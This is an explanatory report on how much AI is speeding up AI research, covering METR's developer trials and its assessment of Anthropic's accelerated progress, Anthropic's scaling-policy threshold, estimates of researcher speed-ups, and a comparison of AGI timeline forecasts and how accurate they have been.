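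METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include slowdowns of up to 9%, so the trial did not establish that AI sped up either group.

METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

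Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and that AI shortens eight of them by 5% and the other two by 90%. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial's measured saving is 5%, even though AI cuts the whole workload from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%.

METR therefore calls its estimates a likely lower bound, but it can't tell how far off they are. Some developers worked on something else while their agents ran, which made it hard to record how long a task took. METR has considered deciding whether AI is allowed for each developer rather than for each task. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

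Trials like these measure how fast people finish tasks, but the pace of AI progress also depends on computing power and on whether the extra work leads to better models.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR addressed that question more directly by studying an AI company from the inside. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

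The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
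| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The estimate that progress has sped up to 1.9 times the old rate is less certain than its confidence interval makes it look. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate down to 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, or up to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

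METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, so part of its acceleration may be a return to a more normal pace.

The newer, unreleased models in METR's data suggest that progress is still faster than before, rather than having jumped once. With only the public models, one could argue that scores jumped when Mythos arrived and otherwise rose at the old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope, and found that scores then rose 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. dprkay suspects that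 the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The errors in the scores are too large to rule out either version.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that outsiders cannot check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, explaining that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It might strengthen the case for a doubling, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published figures alone are good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on benchmarks, and weaker evidence for a doubling.

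### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed without AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

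Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated in an earlier period, seemingly because of reasoning models. A new training method can therefore produce a faster trend even if people do all the research. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup at Anthropic in late 2025. Of the 11 researchers it quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

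METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But companies also use computing power to test ideas before a large training run. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's contribution to labour, which is consistent with his conclusion that AI's share is below half.

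Davidson (2026) disagrees about the facts, writing in *Updates from METR report* that only labour growth has accelerated, while compute has grown as before. Data on how much compute Anthropic allocates to experiments would help settle this. Tadepalli's argument would matter for policy even if AI prompted Anthropic to buy the extra chips, because a limit on research compute would then slow progress more than one would expect from METR's 80% figure.

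### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

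In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it thought Anthropic had not supported that conclusion adequately. METR said that the staff survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

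In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

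The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public learned less from "not yet" than Anthropic knew. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

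Cotra reads the November assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable but does not follow directly from the 1.9-fold figure, because the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic's pace before October 2025 was unusually slow, the same progress would be a smaller multiple of its best earlier rate. In early November, Anthropic stated in documents for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended them to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

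### Cotra's conversion from progress to labour

Cotra worked backwards from the doubling of overall progress to estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and each step of that inference requires a separate assumption.

| What speeds up | Assumption | Speed-up required |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | AI has roughly doubled it | 2 times |
| Better algorithms | Training compute grows no faster than before | 2–3 times |
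| Research labour, at the start | Labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before | 4–9 times |
| Research labour, after months of faster progress | Ideas have become harder to find | About 10 times |

Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to contribute half of all progress. If the total has risen from 1 to 2 and compute still contributes 0.5, algorithms must now contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they would now have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because METR is unsure about both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

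If experiments matter as much as labour, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so the range for labour is the square of the figure for algorithms. Cotra's tenfold figure means that every researcher works ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate and obstruct one another's work.

The last step accounts for the fact that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose Anthropic's staff and its computing power for experiments each used to double every year. Labour would have to double four times a year to keep algorithms improving at 2.5 times the old rate with compute growing as before. Hiring would supply one of those doublings, so AI would have to supply the other three. The speed-up from AI would therefore need to grow eightfold every year to keep progress from slowing again.

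The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's estimate with all developers included, the same steps imply that labour has sped up by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If Tadepalli is right that experiments have grown faster too, the implied labour speed-up is smaller. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported for their best internal model. METR gives those reports little weight because they came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji. The staff were also judging their own speed, which the developers in METR's first trial misjudged badly.

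### Kwa's lower estimate

In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa reached a much lower figure, a 2.83-fold increase in research output, from the amount of code Anthropic produces. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that new code is as useful as old code. If coding and other work matter equally, research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, and the square root of eight is about 2.83.

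An eightfold rise in code implies that AI has sped up a researcher's work as a whole by a factor close to 2.8, whether code is a good or a poor replacement for other work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers move their time out of coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. If it is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up in coding is enough.

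The assumption about the quality of the code matters much more. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote more lines per task, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Correcting for that reduces the increase from 8 times to 4.4 times, and the researcher's speed-up to 2.1 times. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. The speed-up would then be 1.6 times. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, and others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

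Kwa uses the same model as Tadepalli and keeps computing power for experiments unchanged. He calculates that his uncorrected figure of 2.83 would make software progress 1.77 times as fast. Under the first step of Cotra's method, that would make overall progress about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, which matches METR's lower estimate and dprkay's guess for much of 2026.

Kwa's figure is older than Cotra's and covers only AI's help with code, so both could be right. But under Kwa's assumptions, a tenfold speed-up would require 100 times as much code as before AI. Cotra's estimate is therefore hard to accept unless AI also makes people much faster at choosing, designing and interpreting experiments. A record of how Anthropic's researchers spend their time would be better evidence than another poll.

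### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration will compound. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Davidson considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research completely, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had thought. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A modest rise in benchmark scores has brought a large rise in research labour, which strengthens one part of the feedback loop between AI capabilities and AI research. The extra labour has also helped even though compute has not grown any faster, which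 counts against the view that scarce compute prevents any such gain. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, once AI has multiplied labour much further.

Better data may not end the disagreement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* argues that experts hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same evidence differently. METR's doubling will look like a temporary gain to someone who expects compute to run short, and like the start of an explosion to someone who expects labour to replace experiments. The eightfold calculation suggests a useful test. If progress stays at double the old pace for another year and compute growth doesn't speed up much, then either the help from AI must still be growing quickly, or the difficulty of finding new ideas must be rising more slowly than Cotra assumes.

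Cost could also limit the growth of AI labour. dprkay estimates from a graph published by OpenAI that a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use doubled their spending on AI between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day, or nearly $1.9 million over 250 working days. dprkay thinks that a few more doublings would make this unaffordable even if the true cost is only a tenth of that, and that using AI more economically might delay the limit by only a few months.

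### Research tasks and new ideas

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". AI could still have sped up Anthropic's research a great deal, because it can do much of the work without supplying the best ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Suppose a team used to test 100 ideas a year and five worked. If AI writes the code and the team tests 300 of its own ideas, 12 might work, even though the additional ideas are less promising. The team would then make 2.4 times as many discoveries.

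AI can also complete some very large tasks when the results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that by March 2026 well-equipped public models could complete half of the easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. Models are 90% reliable only on much shorter tasks. AI companies have plenty of easily checked work, including building tools and speeding up existing code, but no program can immediately check whether a new training method is worth pursuing.

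The time an agent saves depends on how long people take to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds at such tasks half the time, and the person does the task whenever the agent fails. Using the agent saves an hour and a quarter on average if checking takes 15 minutes, but nothing if checking takes an hour and a half.

AI's current help could speed up research only so far if people remained the only source of good ideas, because a team can't test more ideas than it has. If a model invented a training method as good as the best recent ones from human researchers, that would be stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop than another increase in the amount of code produced.

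## How are arrival dates forecast, and how accurate have the forecasts been?

Forecasts made in 2026 for when AI will match or beat experts at nearly all mental work range from 2027 to about 2050. Forecasters get such dates by comparing AI's computing power with the brain's, extending a measured trend, simulating how AI will speed up its own development, or polling a panel. Most forecasters underestimated progress over the past two years. How much that error should change current forecasts depends on what caused it.

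### Computing power as a yardstick

In 2020, before anyone measured time horizons, Cotra used biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report on "biological anchors" reasoned that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while a person grows up, so training an AI might take about as many. If training also had to repeat the work of evolution, it might take 10^41 operations.

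Cotra gave each guess a weight and then worked out when a project could afford that much computing. To do this, she forecast how much companies would spend on one training run, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the computing needed. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The two guesses are 17 powers of ten apart, so even if effective compute grew tenfold every year, the dates they imply would be 17 years apart. The low guess has already failed, since GPT-4's training used roughly 20 times that much compute in 2022. The dates also depend on the growth forecasts. When researchers kept Cotra's anchors but used growth figures from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2050 fell to about 20%.

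### Extending a measured trend

Forecasters can extrapolate from the time horizons of current models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings longer. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, as METR estimates for models released since 2024, it would reach a month in January 2027. METR's two slower estimates, which also include older models, give June 2027 and February 2028.

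The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, slightly narrower than the one Cotra gives.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | If doubling takes 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
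| 60.6 hours | 1.5 | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |

The dates in the bottom row have all passed, but in its November update METR estimates that the newest models can do tasks of about a working week, not a month. The middle row is closer, since its doubling time of 131 days gives a 40-hour horizon in late September 2026. This agreement is only rough support for the method, because METR had changed its tasks by the November update. Extrapolating from 40 hours in November at METR's current doubling time of about 110 days gives a month-long horizon in June 2027.

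A model with a month-long time horizon would not be AGI. It would still fail half of month-long tasks, and METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. Longer jobs may also need different skills. A commenter on Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* pointed out that a junior programmer who can finish projects lasting several weeks cannot necessarily plan and guide a program with a million lines of code.

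Even automating programming may require a much longer horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that it requires an 80% horizon of about a year. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 70 minutes, so reaching a year would take 10.7 more doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would happen in December 2029. Until spring 2026, Kokotajlo had assumed a three-year horizon, which would make the date seven months later. The group admits that it is unclear whether any task length would be enough.

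### Models in which AI speeds up research

Kokotajlo's group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. The scenario describes one plausible course of events, and many things could delay it by years.

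The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the single story with a simulation that gives a range of dates for several milestones:

- Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI researcher: a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

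The preferred starting point in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) is how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

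The date is sensitive to both estimates. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as reports from Anthropic's staff suggest after some correction, the automated coder arrives in November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, and the doubling time is five months, it arrives in spring 2030.

After that milestone, the AI Futures Project's model simulates how AI labour, computing power and "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run) combine to improve AI further. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland disagree about how quickly AI will acquire research taste. Lifland calculated that using his lower estimate of that speed in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

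The group also estimated when the automated coder would arrive from time horizons and from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group says it may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

METR's November report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets the report as showing that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

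Simple extrapolations of research taste, automation and staff-reported speed-ups gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when the group kept only the simulations in which AI had multiplied progress by 1.7. That date deserves less weight than the others because so few simulations produced this figure that the ones kept are unusual, and their inputs may be wrong in other ways.

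The revision also depends heavily on one company and one uncertain number. If progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3 in total, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have multiplied progress by about 1.2. In the spring, Todd reported that the group's default model put the start of an intelligence explosion about two years after that point, which would now mean late 2028.

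### Asking a panel

Panels can answer questions even when there is no trend to extrapolate. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

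*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports its panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when most panel members would agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

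The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' was 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

The same survey suggests that these forecasters may underestimate how fast AI is improving. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of just over three hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. Reaching eight hours from there takes 1.4 doublings, or about nine months even at METR's slowest doubling rate. For the 2030 forecast to be right, the trend would have to slow almost immediately.

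Panel forecasts can also mislead because of how organisers ask the questions and report the answers. An earlier LEAP survey asked what share of the panel would eventually judge progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid. A respondent who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" does not necessarily see a 25% chance of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after critics objected to how it had presented the answers.

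### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Forecasts from companies and investors often have looser definitions, or none. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, might be only one or two years away, though it could take much longer. In October, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will know how to grade this prediction because it has no definition of AGI.

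The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive, one with stricter requirements than the other. In February 2026, its users forecast February 2028 under the looser requirements and July 2033 under the stricter ones, according to Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026).

| Forecaster | When they said it | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
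| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly 2027 or 2028, possibly much later |
| Metaculus, easier question | February 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including a conversation test and a video game | February 2028 |
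| Metaculus, harder question | February 2026 | A system that passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car | July 2033 |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | AI that could do over 90% of jobs better and more cheaply, including physical ones | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | May 2026 | AI that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
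| LEAP experts | May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Changing the requirements moved the Metaculus forecast by more than five years. Physical work seems to account for part of the difference. One summit attendee said their date would have been one to three years earlier if only computer jobs counted.

Wording can have a much larger effect. Futures of Intelligence notes that the median in expert surveys moves by about 70 years when the question changes from AI doing all tasks to AI automating all occupations. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could automate every occupation. The gap therefore mostly reflects how unstable the answers are, rather than a difference in what the two milestones require.

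But most of the roughly 20-year gap between Lifland's group and the LEAP panel must come from different beliefs about the speed of progress, including what forecasters learned between May and November, rather than from definitions. The group's milestone is harder in most respects, since it requires AI to match top experts instead of beating the 90th percentile, so if definitions were the main cause, the group's date would be later than the panel's. LEAP's cost limit and its requirement that most panellists agree could add a few years, though probably not 20. The group also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which favours an earlier date.

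Forecasters can be unsure whether a milestone has been reached even after a company announces it, because definitions differ. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, gave only a 43% chance that the system met the milestone FutureSearch was tracking, mainly because that milestone required the system to be "autonomous".

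### What forecasters got wrong

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including some Todd made as a member of the LEAP panel, with the past 18 months of progress.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
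| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts were closer, but their forecasts were also too low. But forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

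Company leaders' forecasts came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. An error of that proportion matters more for AGI than for a product launch. Amodei's one or two years, stretched by the same factor of up to three, would become one to six years, extending the range to 2032.

Leaders' boldest claims did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks two of them as missed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site selects the "loudest" predictions, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate leaders' forecasts are in general.

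Other records are less one-sided than Todd's. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 62% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and models scored 82%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a survey of 352 AI scientists six years later and judged their expectations roughly correct overall. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own 69 predictions since 2018.

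Unlike most forecasts, which expected too little progress, *AI 2027* expected slightly too much. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's help to researchers was only 17% of the predicted level. A member of the group replied that company revenue had since overtaken the scenario. AI's help to researchers may have done so too, since Lifland and colleagues now put it five months ahead of schedule. That measure has changed so much in a few months that it is probably too noisy to use for forecasting a date.

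### Should past underestimates make forecasts earlier?

Todd's results reflect one large surprise more than five separate ones. The benchmarks, time horizons and revenue all depend on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who misjudged that rate would get most of them wrong. Todd says this happened to him. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he predicted a trend about halfway between that and the old one. He had corrected this by the end of the year, and his forecasts became more accurate.

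Suppose a forecaster thought that AGI was ten doublings away and that each would take seven months. Fourteen months later, AI has improved by four doublings instead of the expected two. The time remaining depends on how the forecaster explains the faster progress.

| Explanation | Doublings left | Months for each | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surprise: two doublings, as expected | 8 | 7 | 56 |
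| Progress is permanently faster | 6 | 3.5 | 21 |
| Progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Progress is faster, but AGI needs 16 doublings in total | 12 | 3.5 | 42 |
| Progress jumped once, and AGI needs 16 doublings | 12 | 7 | 84 |

Every explanation except the last implies that AGI will arrive sooner. The last two apply if the tests cover less of real work than the forecaster thought. Epoch AI's finding that no leading model met its standard for employees on any task gives those two explanations some support, as does AI's lack of a large effect on the economy.

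On this record, the LEAP panel has the most reason to revise its forecasts, because those for time horizons were still far behind the trend in May. Lifland's group has little reason to move its dates earlier again, because it has already adopted the faster trend and its earlier scenario predicted faster progress than occurred.

Forecasters have also changed direction before. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 forecasts that use similar definitions. Several moved later during 2025, but all those updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would help researchers less before that point. METR's report is evidence against that assumption, but the AI Futures Project has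 reversed direction within a year and could do so again.

### The case for later dates

The strongest reason to expect later dates is that automating AI research may not quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people with late forecasts usually doubt this step. They expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold AI back. METR's report should hardly change their minds, because it studied only AI research. Someone could accept that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 and still expect AI to take many more years to outperform top lawyers, managers and surgeons.

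Lifland's group treats that step as one more result of faster research. Its model assumes progress on data keeps up with progress on algorithms, although Lifland guesses modelling data separately would lengthen the forecasts slightly. Nobody has observed an AI system that could do all AI research, so there is no direct evidence about what would follow.

Rising costs could also slow progress. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies cannot keep increasing their computing power at the current rate for long after 2030, because doing so would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI has not arrived by then, it might take many more years of gradual improvements. A forecaster who accepts this should give each of the next few years a much higher probability of AGI than each year in the decades after. Two such forecasters could nearly agree and still have very different medians. If one gives AGI a 55%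 chance of arriving before the slowdown and the other gives it 45%, the first forecaster's median falls before the slowdown and the second's may fall many years after it.
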